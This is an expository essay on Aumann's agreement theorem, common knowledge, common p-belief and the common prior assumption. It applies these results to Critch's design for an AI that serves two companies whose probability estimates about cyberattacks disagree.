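Real arguments rarely look like Bob and Carly's. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the difference with an argument about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says the chance is 5% and Alice says 90%. In ordinary life, Alice might hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. According to Aaronson, if they share a prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average. He might go to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to fall short of 90% rather than overshoot it.

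The reason is again a fact about averages, as Carly's announcement of 1/2 in the nine-state example illustrates. She thinks the state is one of 1 to 4. Bob will reply 1/3 if the state is 1, 2 or 3, and 1 if it is 4. His average reply across the four states is 1/2, the figure she has just announced.

But Aaronson's claim is slightly too strong, as Bob's first announcement shows. Bob says 1/3, having seen that the state is 1, 2 or 3. In all three states Carly will reply 1/2, so he can be sure that her figure will be higher than his. The average comes out right only over all six states in which Bob would have said 1/3. Carly's reply would be 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. So it is someone who has heard Bob's figure, and knows nothing more, who should expect Carly's reply to match it on average. Bob himself should expect this only if his figure gives away everything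 relevant that he has seen. (Aaronson's results on the length of conversations need only the average over all six states, so they are unaffected.)

Hanson's original theorem applies only to public predictions. If two people share a prior, neither can *publicly* foresee the direction in which the other will disagree. Bob knows privately that Carly will reply with a higher figure, but he can't truthfully tell her so. If he had seen {4, 5, 6}, he would have expected her reply to average 1/6, below his own figure. So if he told her "you will still be above me", she would realise that he had seen {1, 2, 3} and drop to 1/3 at once, making his prediction false.

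Hanson's result applies at any point in a conversation, unlike the theorems about where one ends, and it holds even if the parties are receiving new private information. He thinks this makes it easier to test, though still hard. Everyday experience already seems to conflict with what it predicts. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students, Aaronson (2015) imagines a friend who gives a liberal opinion, hears a more conservative reply and then reconsiders. Everyone expects the friend's new opinion to be more liberal than the reply. Between honest reasoners with a common prior, nobody could openly predict this. Their opinions would shift in no predictable direction until they agreed, and Aaronson remarks that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like that.

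The two companies could test this on themselves by checking whether the second, after saying 20%, can openly and reliably predict that the first will still be above 20% when it next speaks. If it can, they don't share a prior, they don't trust each other's figures, or at least one of them isn't updating as the theorem requires.

The estimates alone would not settle the matter, though, because almost any finite exchange of them could have come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove in *Rational Dialogues*. One person can say 3/4 and the other 1/4 for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. The only exception is an exchange in which one person announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree.

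The construction of such conversations starts from a situation in which the two people agree and works backwards. To add an earlier announcement, it adds extra states to each of the speaker's cells, with probabilities chosen so that he would announce the same figure whatever he had seen. His announcement therefore reveals nothing. The extra states are also chosen so that the listener would have recognised any of them and been certain about the event. Her reply, a figure strictly between 0 and 1, therefore rules out the extra states, and the rest of the conversation continues as before.

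So even if the two companies repeat 70% and 20% to each other for a month, their beliefs may still be changing. A designer who read only the minutes of their meetings could easily mistake this for settled disagreement.

### Settled disagreement requires different priors

Aumann's theorem also implies that if two parties' posteriors are common knowledge and differ, and the theorem's other premises hold, then the parties don't have a common prior. Any design that assumes settled disagreement therefore also assumes that the parties started from different priors, even if its designer doesn't say so.

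Critch's framework allows this, since each principal's outlook can have its own probabilities. But it excludes perhaps the most natural explanation for principals' disagreement, that they have seen different things. Suppose the companies' figures of 70% and 20% differ only because the second company has found a flaw in the software. A long enough honest exchange of estimates would then bring them to the same figure. If the companies came to agree in this way about everything the AI might observe, Critch's shifting weights would have no further use.

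The argument also weakens the defence of persistent disagreement that relied on one state's secret intelligence. Aaronson points out that, for reasoners with a common prior, someone's opinion is already a powerful summary of what that person knows. The second state could therefore update on the first state's figure, and neither would have to declassify anything. If both states' figures are common knowledge and still differ, secrecy alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps one state suspects the other of bluffing, or they interpret the same kinds of evidence differently.

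Different priors don't always make common knowledge of disagreement possible, however. Feinberg (1995), in *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem*, found that they do in a variety of cases, but gave a counterexample to the general claim. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, gives a simple case where they don't. Suppose it is common knowledge that one trader always knows what a security is worth. Nobody else will trade with her, whatever their priors, because it can't be common knowledge that they disagree with someone who is known to be right.

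Galanis shows that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that some trader would recognise the highest or lowest possible value if it occurred. For example, an expert may be unable to measure how much oil a well holds but would know if it were dry. However, the parties' announcements can make this condition fail. Once the expert announces an estimate above zero, everyone can rule out a dry well, and her knowledge no longer prevents a commonly known disagreement about how much oil there is. Galanis therefore requires the condition to hold after the parties have stopped revising their estimates.

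Aumann thought that trying to reconcile people's probabilities makes sense if the people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. A designer usually won't know which is the case, and the companies' gap of 50 percentage points may come partly from different information and partly from different priors. Exchanging estimates before they sign would at least remove some of the gap that comes from different information.

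### What the argument takes for granted

The conclusion that honest reasoners can't stay in known disagreement depends on five premises:

| Premise | What it requires | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | The parties' beliefs differ only because they have seen different things | Whether rational parties must start from the same prior |
| Honesty | The parties announce their real estimates and trust each other to do so | Why informed people keep disagreeing |
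| Correct updating | Each party draws every inference that Bayes' rule allows | How much conversation it takes to agree; Why informed people keep disagreeing |
| Known partitions | Each party knows what the other would have seen in every possible state | The case that the parties' beliefs never become common knowledge |
| Common knowledge | Each announcement becomes common knowledge among the parties | The case that the parties' beliefs never become common knowledge |

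Honesty is a particular problem for parties negotiating over an AI. If Bob knows that Alice can gain by falsely reporting 50%, he has less reason to treat her figure as a summary of what she has seen. People may also be dishonest with themselves. In *Are disagreements honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) suggest that much disagreement comes from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others do. Since people disapprove of this attitude in others, Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest.

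Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors in updating. Some failures don't undermine the theorem, which Samet extended to people who are unaware of their own ignorance. Others matter more. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos identifies five especially important properties of information processing, including that people know what they know.

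Aumann argued that the premise about partitions adds no restriction, since a full description of a state already includes what each party learns in it. The premise seems the most demanding because it appears to require each company to know everything the other might have observed. But if the first company isn't sure whether the second has read a certain security report, the designer of the model can split each state into one where the second company has read it and one where it hasn't. The number of states grows with every such uncertainty. Aaronson also raises, but doesn't resolve, the puzzle that each party's brain would have to represent all the possible states of both brains, including its own.

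The philosopher Harvey Lederman lists further assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem omits. Besides sharing a prior and updating on it correctly, the parties must have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each of them updates on it by Bayes' rule and only on true information. Lederman shows that natural ways of weakening any one of these assumptions can allow people with the same prior to have common knowledge of different posteriors. The two companies would therefore need common knowledge of each other's methods as well as each other's figures.

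## The case that the parties' beliefs never become common knowledge

In 2020, three years after publishing a design that assumes common knowledge of the principals' beliefs, Critch told Filan that common knowledge of a disagreement is "very unrealistic for the real world". He was talking about Aumann's theorem, which makes the same assumption, and he thought real disputes fall well short of the theorem's conditions, at ".3 when the theorem requires a 1". The .3 is a figure of speech, since he named no scale and had measured nothing, and it partly reflects his separate doubts about common priors.

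### What the parties are disagreeing about

Filan objected that he often has disputes in which both sides know they disagree. Critch replied that they probably don't know what they disagree about. He imagined two people arguing over whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They spend a while discussing what "privacy" and "should" mean, and finally reach a prediction they disagree about. One expects people without this privacy to end up distressed, and the other doesn't. They may still mean different things by "distressed", even though their disagreement now looks purely factual. One may count a racing mind and slightly sweaty palms, while the other is thinking of something much worse, and they go home without discovering the difference.

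In Critch's experience, people who seem stuck in a disagreement can always find a confusion, a miscommunication or a difference in information if they talk longer. Until then, he said, both sides were "deluded as to the nature of the disagreement".

The two companies could easily be in this position. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that the next attacker will trick an employee into revealing a password, a 50% chance that the attacker will steal passwords through a software flaw and log in with them, and a 30% chance that the attacker will use a flaw alone. The first company counts the middle case as an attack through stolen passwords, so it puts the chance of such an attack at 70%. The second counts it as an attack through unpatched software, so it puts the chance at 20%. An AI that ran Critch's bet on these figures would shift control from one company to the other, even though they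 differ only in how they classify the middle case.

Critch's claim that longer talk "always" uncovers some confusion is hard to test, because people who talk for a week and find none can't rule out finding one in the second week. But even if longer talk only often uncovers confusion, a design that takes the parties' first figures as final will often use the wrong ones. Critch accepted that this counts against his own work. He told Filan that the opportunity to share information and update each other's beliefs is "completely missing from the paper".

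### Messages that may not arrive

Parties who mean exactly the same thing by their words must still get their messages to each other. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse this difficulty through an older puzzle called *coordinated attack*.

Two generals have camped on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. On this night he gets through every time.

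General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn." When it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that the message arrived, so A won't attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B won't attack either. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of "he knows that he knows", but there is always another level.

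No plan can guarantee a joint attack, however many messages are delivered. Suppose one could, and take the smallest number of deliveries that works. That number is at least one, because otherwise B would never hear of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work with one fewer delivery, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

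Halpern and Moses prove that under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the attack is common knowledge when it happens. They also prove that where messages can always fail to arrive, no exchange of messages can make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge if no messages had been sent. So if the two companies email each other their 70% and 20%, the figures never become common knowledge, however many receipts they send.

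Halpern and Moses also show that all parties must acquire common knowledge at the same instant, so uncertainty about timing is enough to prevent it, even in a meeting where everyone hears everything. Suppose a message is certain to arrive but takes either one second or two, and the receiver doesn't know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that the receiver has it. But the receiver may have only just got it, and can't rule out that it took one second, in which case the sender wouldn't yet be sure it had arrived. Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge takes another second. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out the absurd consequence that, because internet delays fluctuate, nothing new that people say in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends.

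Gonczarowski and Moses treat this as a fault in the definition of common knowledge, and propose a new one based on what each party knows when a particular event happens to it. When the sender sends a message, she knows that the receiver will know its contents when he receives it, that he will then know she knew this when she sent it, and so on. Under this definition, even a note carried by a pigeon that takes seven or eight hours becomes common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses prove an agreement theorem for the new definition and use it to show that the standard protocol still leads to agreement when delivery times are uncertain. Their definition works for late messages but not for lost ones, so a designer has more reason to worry about unreliable delivery than about delay.

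In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson advised his colleagues to rely less on common knowledge. He accepted that the rules of trading are presumably common knowledge, but called game theory "deficient to the extent it assumes other features to be commonknowledge", such as one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information. Critch assumes common knowledge of the policy, which resembles common knowledge of the trading rules, but also of the principals' posteriors, which is close to what Wilson warned against.

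### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that the problem can survive even among people who accept a small risk. His *electronic mail game*, which Lederman sets out in the thesis *Uncommon Knowledge*, can be retold with the two companies.

Each company can keep its systems running or shut them down. There is probably no attack, in which case both do best by keeping their systems running. If there is an attack, both do best by shutting down. Each company gets 1 if both make the right choice and 0 if both make the wrong one. A company that shuts down alone gets −2, whether or not there is an attack, and the other company gets 0.

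Only the first company can detect an attack. If it does, its computer automatically emails the second company's computer. Each computer then automatically acknowledges every message it receives, including acknowledgements, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each company sees only how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

Suppose that the first company carries on when there is no attack, as seems sensible. The rest follows in steps:

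1. If the second company has received nothing, there is almost certainly no attack and the first company is carrying on. The second should carry on too.
2. Suppose the first company has detected an attack, sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or the reply did, which had a 0.99% chance. The first possibility is slightly likelier, at 50.25%, and in that case the second company has heard nothing and will carry on. Shutting down is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. Carrying on is worth 0, so the first company carries on in spite of the attack.
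3. Suppose the second company has received one message, replied and heard nothing more. Its reply probably got lost, by the same arithmetic, which would leave the first company in the position described in step 2. The second company carries on.
4. The same reasoning applies after two messages, after seventeen and after any other number.

After a long exchange, each company knows about the attack, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. Yet in the only equilibrium in which the first company behaves sensibly, both act as if the news had never got through. If the attack were common knowledge, there would also be an equilibrium in which both shut down.

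Real people do better than this. According to Lederman, players in experiments do coordinate on the better outcome, though less often than when the news is announced publicly.

### Whether near-common knowledge is enough

A natural reply is that the parties don't need certainty at every level, only high confidence. Game theorists express this idea by replacing "knows" with "gives probability at least p". A fact is *common p-belief* between two parties if each gives it probability at least p, each gives probability at least p to both of them doing so, and so on without end.

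This definition helps explain the email game. If the first company sends one message and neither computer acknowledges anything, the first company is 99% sure that the message arrived. When it does arrive, the attack is common 0.99-belief. Shutting down is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 to the first company, so both can safely do it. If acknowledgements can continue without limit, whoever sent the last message thinks it probably got lost, and the attack is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. The acknowledgements add levels of knowledge but reduce common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) uses a closely related example to show how extra information can have this effect. Rubinstein also found that players can coordinate if they expect only a limited number of messages and failures are rare enough.

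For parties who share a prior, common p-belief also limits how far apart their estimates can be. Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that if the parties' posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) halved this bound to 1 − p.

The proof resembles the one about pupils in classes and teams. Suppose that at least 90% of a school's choir also plays in its orchestra, and at least 90% of the orchestra also sings in the choir. The two groups must have similar shares of girls, because they consist mostly of the same pupils. If x is the share of girls among the pupils who do both, each group's share must lie between 0.9x and 0.9x + 0.1, so the two shares differ by at most ten percentage points. In the theorem, the choir is the set of states in which the first party is confident enough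 that the figures are what they seem, the orchestra is the corresponding set for the second party, and the girls are the states in which the event occurs.

| p | Largest gap by Monderer and Samet's bound | Largest gap by Neeman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.9 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 0.3 | 140 points | 70 points |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 100 points, so the older bound rules out nothing once p falls to 0.5. At p = 0.3, Neeman's bound still rules out differences, but only those of more than 70 points. He gives an example that reaches this bound exactly. It has three states, with probabilities of 7/17, 3/17 and 7/17, and the event occurs in the first two. The first party can't tell state 1 from state 2, and the second can't tell state 2 from state 3. In state 2, the first party is certain of the event and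 the second gives it a probability of 30%. Each party gives state 2 itself a probability of 30%, so the two figures are common 0.3-belief.

If p were as low as Critch's .3, which isn't itself a value of p, the two companies could share a prior, reason perfectly and still assign probabilities of 70% and 20%. With a common prior, a 50-point gap is possible only if p is 0.5 or less. So if a designer had good reason to think the figures were common 0.9-belief, the gap would be strong evidence that the companies' priors differ. If p is low, the gap is only weak evidence about their priors, and the figures may well change when the companies learn more about each other. Critch's design therefore requires different priors even when beliefs are only nearly common knowledge.

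High confidence at every link in a chain of "the first believes that the second believes" is not always enough for common p-belief. Morris constructs cases in which a fact almost always has such a chain, with probability at least p at every link, but never becomes common belief even at a level just above one half. However, he shows that approximate agreement needs only a weaker condition, *weak common p-belief*, which allows each party to ignore some of its information. The companies would meet this condition if the second says 20% in at least 90% of the cases where the first says 70%, and the first says 70% in at least 90% of the cases where the second says 20%. The argument about the choir then applies directly, and with a common prior the figures could differ by at most ten points.

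Two recent papers extend these bounds while keeping the common prior. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, generalise Neeman's result to parties who don't use ordinary probabilities. A *plausibility measure* only has to put events in a partial order, so it can describe an analyst who ranks threats as more or less likely without assigning percentages. They prove one version of the theorem for measures whose values can be suitably added and multiplied, and another that drops multiplication but requires certain plausibilities to be comparable. When a model of belief meets neither set of conditions, the result typically fails or becomes trivial. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, allow for small errors both in recognising an event and in what follows from it, and their results cover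 parties who exchange information over a noisy channel.

### Acting without common knowledge

Lederman questions whether people need common knowledge, or anything close to it, to act together. He imagines the generals failing to attack after exchanging seventeen messages, then having to explain to the king, "With only 17 messages, I just wasn't ready to attack."

He argues that a general needs only to believe the other will attack for his own attack to be rational. Suppose an angel visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other is going to attack. Neither knows what the other has heard, so the attack is not common knowledge, yet both would be right to go ahead. Without an angel, each general can estimate how likely the other is to attack after a given number of messages. Most people's estimates soon get close to 1, and then attacking is worth the risk.

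He gives a similar answer to the email game. The argument for carrying on assumes that both companies reason through unlimited levels and expect each other to do so. If the first company thinks the second probably reasons only a step or two ahead, as people usually do, shutting down can be its best choice.

Lederman gives the example of a game show. Two contestants see a small tree and each other's faces, but can't speak. If the tree is taller than six inches and both press a button, each wins a million dollars. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the tree is shorter, pays $10,000. The tree is five feet ten inches tall, so clearly they both press. Suppose each can judge the tree's height to within six inches and the other's best guess to within one inch. A contestant whose guess is exactly right knows that the tree is at least 5′4″. She knows only that her partner knows it is at least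 5′3″, and only that he knows that she knows it is at least 5′2″. Each further level lowers the height by an inch, so after about sixty levels it is no longer above six inches. That the tree is taller than six inches is therefore not common knowledge, even though both contestants can plainly see it.

These examples suggest that two companies can sign a contract and run an AI together without common knowledge of each other's beliefs. But Critch assumed common knowledge to keep the parties' beliefs stable, not to get them to act together. Lederman's examples don't show that beliefs stay stable without it, and in Aumann's four-state example they changed. Lederman does note that results stated in terms of common knowledge often need only a finite number of levels. The companies might therefore reach stable beliefs well short of common knowledge, though they would find it hard to tell how many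 levels they needed.

### Whether a record kept by the AI would help

An AI that serves both companies could keep a record of every forecast they make and show it to both. Halpern and Moses describe an ideal version of this, in which several computers share one memory and what they know depends only on its contents. Whatever one of them knows is then common knowledge among them all. But if each has its own memory and they exchange messages, they can all know something without it being common knowledge.

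Most real records are closer to the second case, because each party reads its own copy. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) studies this problem for the public ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar systems. Honest users' copies must match except in the last few entries, and they must also catch up with each other within a known time. Without the second guarantee, one user's copy might stop growing, and that user would never learn that another had seen a contract. Together, these guarantees give honest users a delayed form of common knowledge, in which everyone will know within a fixed time that everyone will know within that time, and so on. Real protocols provide the guarantees only with high probability.

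A shared clock can help the parties reach common knowledge. Halpern and Pass give the example of a contract that comes into force at noon if the lawyers have received all the signatures by 11:30. If it is common knowledge that the lawyers' messages arrive within five minutes, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force. The AI could likewise publish both companies' forecasts in the morning and treat them as read from noon.

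Such a record could make it common p-belief, with p very close to 1, that the first company *stated* 70%. It wouldn't establish whether the company believes 70% or what it means by "an attack through stolen passwords". Suppose each company is 99.9% sure that both have read the same record, 80% sure that the other's figure is sincere and 80% sure that they interpret the question in the same way. If it treats these as independent, it is only about 64% sure that the figures are what they seem. The companies' actual beliefs then can't be common p-belief for any p above 0.64, and even perfect record-keeping would hardly change that. The AI could raise p much more by getting both companies to classify a few dozen past attacks before they forecast the next one, which would immediately reveal the confusion over the label.

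A long record would also let the companies apply the weaker condition that Morris identified. Suppose that, over several hundred similar questions, the first company nearly always says 70% when the second says 20%, and the second nearly always says 20% when the first says 70%. The two figures then refer to almost the same cases, and the predicted event can't happen in both 70% and 20% of them. At least one company would learn from the outcomes that its forecasts were wrong.

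## Whether rational parties must start from the same prior

Aumann's theorem and its weaker versions all assume that the parties share a prior. If two companies can rationally start from different priors, they can learn everything about each other's views and still stay at 70% and 20%. Critch's design needs such lasting disagreement to be possible. Game theorists have argued about whether rational parties must share a prior since the 1960s, when Harsanyi built a common prior into his theory of games whose players know different things. They often call the assumption the *Harsanyi doctrine*.

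### Differences in belief as differences in information

The main argument for the doctrine is that people who have always had exactly the same information have "no rational basis" for giving different probabilities, as Aumann (1987) put it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. People with different information may still reasonably differ. Aumann contrasted probabilities with tastes, since people ask experts how likely things are but can't sensibly ask them what to like. People also criticise each other for wishful thinking, which would make no sense if probabilities were as personal as tastes.

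Aumann also thought that theories without a common prior are not informative enough. He gives a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Sensible players would both play safe, and the first would win 1 from the second. But if their priors may differ, there is another equilibrium in which they gamble for stakes of 9, each believing he has a 2/3 chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 3, although their gains must add up to zero. Aumann complained that this hides the players' conflict of interests. Alice and Bob's bet on the cake works the same way, so his complaint applies to the gain that Critch's design is meant to capture.

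If someone objects that people's priors simply differ, Aaronson asks what made them differ. Perhaps the first company's head of security began her career at a bank that had lost money to password thieves. That experience counts as information, and before it she may have had the same prior as her counterpart at the second company. If their priors already differed, something earlier must have caused the difference, and the same reply applies to that cause. Aaronson follows the regress back through friends and kindergarten teachers to DNA at conception. Even there, he asks why you should favour your own prior, which for all you know was "switched by accident" with someone else's at birth.

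Cowen and Hanson start the same regress from a single person. Most people think your beliefs on Tuesday should be your beliefs on Monday plus what you learned in between, so both selves should have the same prior. If the reason is that the earlier self caused the later one, the same reasoning extends back through conception to your parents and eventually to an ancestor of all humans. Most people would rather stop at conception. But then, they argue, DNA has far too few bits to encode opinions on all the topics people disagree about.

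Genes could still encode the belief that one reasons better than other people, which Cowen and Hanson blame for much disagreement. They object that this belief depends on who holds it. Under John's prior, John reasons better than Mary if he is John, and Mary reasons better if he is Mary. How well John reasons should depend on things like his education and experience, not on whether "I" refers to John or Mary.

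The regress shows that differences in belief have causes, but its last step, that everyone had the same probabilities before those causes acted, does not follow. Someone whom nothing has yet influenced may have no probabilities at all.

Harsanyi hoped rules such as simplicity would fill this gap by picking out a single rational prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects that this can't work for events that depend on what people decide. Ann's correct probability for such an event depends on what Bob will do, which depends on Bob's prior. Unless she already thinks Bob follows the same rules, she has no reason to use them to predict him. Cyberattacks are events of this kind, because attackers choose their methods partly by guessing what defenders expect.

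### What a party must believe about the origin of its prior

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, has an argument that doesn't need a first moment at which everyone agreed. It asks what a party with an unusual prior must believe about how it came to have that prior. Suppose the two companies have shared all their information and still say 70% and 20%, so that only their priors differ. The argument then goes as follows:

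1. In a standard model nobody can be unsure about anyone's prior, so a company can't ask what it would have believed if its history had been different. Hanson enlarges the model. Each state now specifies both what the world is like and which prior each party received.
2. Each party has a *pre-prior*, which is a probability distribution over these larger states. It expresses the party's view of the genetic, cultural or other processes that hand out priors. Different parties may have different pre-priors.
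3. Each party's prior must fit its pre-prior. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*. If q₁ is the first party's pre-prior, and p₁ and p₂ are the priors that the two parties received, then q₁(event, given p₁ and p₂) = p₁(event).
4. In the actual case, the first company received 70% and the second received 20%. By step 3, the first company's pre-prior must give password theft a probability of 70% in this case.
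5. Now suppose the priors had been swapped. By step 3, the first company's pre-prior must give password theft a probability of only 20% in that case.
6. If the first company thought that a swap was possible and had nothing to do with how attackers behave, these two probabilities would have to be equal. They aren't, so it can't think this.

The first company must therefore believe that it would have received a lower prior only if password theft really were less likely. It must also believe that the second company's prior adds no further information, because p₂ doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula in step 3. The second company must believe the reverse. They can keep their different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

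Hanson thinks people rarely have grounds for such beliefs. His example is two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. If their priors differ because of genes for optimism or pessimism, each got those genes by a lottery unrelated to the size of the universe. Likewise, if you inherited your mother's optimism and your sister inherited your father's pessimism, the rules of inheritance don't make your attitude more accurate than hers. Hanson finds the same problem with culture. Children copy the adults around them, and the usual theories give no reason to think that some children are much better than others at copying true beliefs.

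Critch appealed to genes and culture when he told Filan that common priors are unrealistic. He said that a person's prior is old and comes from before they have met many other people, and that even educated adults may know only their own culture. This plausibly explains why priors differ, but by Hanson's argument it is also a reason to distrust one's own. The first company might trace its 70% to its founders' upbringing, but that upbringing probably has no connection with what attackers do. Aumann's position leads to a similar conclusion, because he counted upbringing and genetic makeup as information in a broad sense, and information that has no bearing on a question shouldn't change anyone's answer to it.

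Pre-rationality is the most doubtful step. A chemist may think that if she had grown up among alchemists, she would have expected lead to turn into gold. Pre-rationality, applied to that upbringing, requires her to say that lead would then have been more likely to turn into gold. She would surely rather say that she would have been wrong. Hanson can reply that she has evidence the alchemists lacked, and his framework allows for background information. But where the evidence doesn't settle a question, someone may still think that some priors are simply bad and that she was lucky to get a good one. This attitude violates pre-rationality, and Hanson's only defense of the condition is that it is simple and plausible.

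Filan suggested that people from different cultures might also bring their priors together by reasoning, because he thinks of a prior as whatever rules a person now uses to form beliefs, which can include rules of logic learned late in life. Critch agreed that people change their beliefs just by thinking, but said that someone who revises a prior in this way is "changing which Bayesian agent you are". For example, if the second company persuades the first that its way of estimating risks is confused, the first company's figure will change even though neither has learned a new fact about attackers. Critch's framework does not allow for such changes.

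### Whether there was ever a prior to share

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. According to Hédoin, Morris found most defences of common priors to be pragmatic. One is that without a common prior, economists could explain any behaviour by choosing the right priors. Hédoin answers that they can already do this by choosing the right utilities. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes that "anything can happen" once priors differ. For instance, if two parties' priors are close by a suitable measure, posteriors that are common knowledge must be close too.

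Morris also argued that apparently rational people openly agree to disagree all the time, which they could never do if they had common priors. This is weaker evidence against common priors than it looks, because the agreement theorem has several other premises, any of which might fail instead.

The economist Faruk Gul made a more radical criticism in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), which distinguishes two readings of Aumann's model. On the first reading, the parties once had beliefs but no private information. A common prior is then a claim about history, and there is no obvious reason why it should be true. On the second reading, the model describes only the parties' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The prior is then just part of the notation, and it means nothing to say that the parties share one. Two companies founded decades apart by people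 who had never met fit the second reading better.

Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be imaginary. According to Hédoin, Aumann pointed out that arguments from axioms often depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He then proved that parties must have a common prior if they satisfy two axioms: those with the same information have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first axiom restates the common prior assumption, so the proof won't convince anyone who doubts it. This objection seems right. The proof shows that a common prior makes sense without a historical beginning, but it gives no further reason to accept the common prior assumption.

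The parties' current beliefs alone can also be used to test for a common prior. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) builds on a theorem by Morris about *acceptable bets*. In an acceptable bet, the parties' gains and losses always cancel out, no party would expect to lose, whatever it had seen, and at least one party would expect to gain in at least one case. Morris proved that, when there are finitely many states, such a bet exists if and only if the parties' beliefs could not have come from a common prior that gives a positive probability to everything each of them might have seen.

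If the two companies would say 70% and 20% whatever they had seen, an even-money bet of one dollar is acceptable. The first company expects to gain 40 cents by betting on stolen passwords, and the second expects to gain 60 cents by betting against. In state 1 of Aumann's four-state example, the parties' posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3, so both expect to gain when the first pays the second 40 cents for a promise of a dollar if the event occurs. But in state 4, the second party is certain that the event occurs and would expect to lose 60 cents. The bet is therefore not acceptable, as expected for parties who share a prior. To apply the test, a designer would need to know what the companies would have believed in other circumstances as well as what they believe now.

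Hellman and Pintér extend Morris's theorem to infinitely many states. They construct two cases with exactly the same possible common priors, but only one contains an acceptable bet. So knowing every possible common prior is not enough to determine whether the parties' beliefs fit together. They conclude that a common prior is "not necessarily meaningful" and prefer to speak of *consistency of beliefs*. This supports Aumann's view that a historical beginning doesn't matter, but also Gul's suspicion that the prior may not represent anything.

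### Whether shared evidence would remove the difference

Different priors would matter less if their effect faded with experience. Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of personal probability, liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations.

Aumann's example of a coin of unknown bias shows how people with different priors can nearly agree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person uses Aumann's rule, which puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. A friend suspects a trick coin that favors heads, and her prior gives (h + 9)/(n + 12) instead. Before any tosses, their estimates are 50% and 75%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are 50% and 50.3%.

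David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose two people watch the same endless series of observations, and the second gives a positive probability to every event to which the first does, including events that concern the whole series. (This condition is called *absolute continuity*.) The first person can then be certain that their predictions about everything still to come will become arbitrarily close. If the condition holds in both directions, both can be certain of it.

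The condition is easy to break. Suppose the first company is sure that each attack has an independent 70% chance of coming through stolen passwords, and the second is equally sure that the chance is 20%. The first gives probability 1 to a long-run share of 70%, to which the second gives probability 0. After watching a thousand attacks, they will still give 70% and 20% as the chances for the next one. Alice and Bob also break the condition if they regard the colours of successive cakes as independent.

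Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't limit how long the parties' predictions take to merge, and the parties may have to sign a contract long before then. It also covers only what they will eventually observe, so it doesn't guarantee agreement about a hidden fact behind their observations.

For example, suppose a hostile group is preparing a large attack, and each company thinks there is a 50% chance that it will use stolen passwords instead of a flaw in the software. Both companies then see the same report of a spike in failed logins. The first takes spikes for rehearsals. It expects one in 70% of months if the group plans to use passwords and in 30% if it plans to use software. The second takes them for decoys, and its figures are 20% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, their new probabilities that the group will use passwords are:

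- First company: (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%
- Second company: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

The companies began with the same view of the group's plans and saw the same report, but one estimate rose and the other fell because they already had different priors about what a spike means. In Milgrom and Stokey's terms, their beliefs were not concordant. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) observe in *Diverging Opinions* that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

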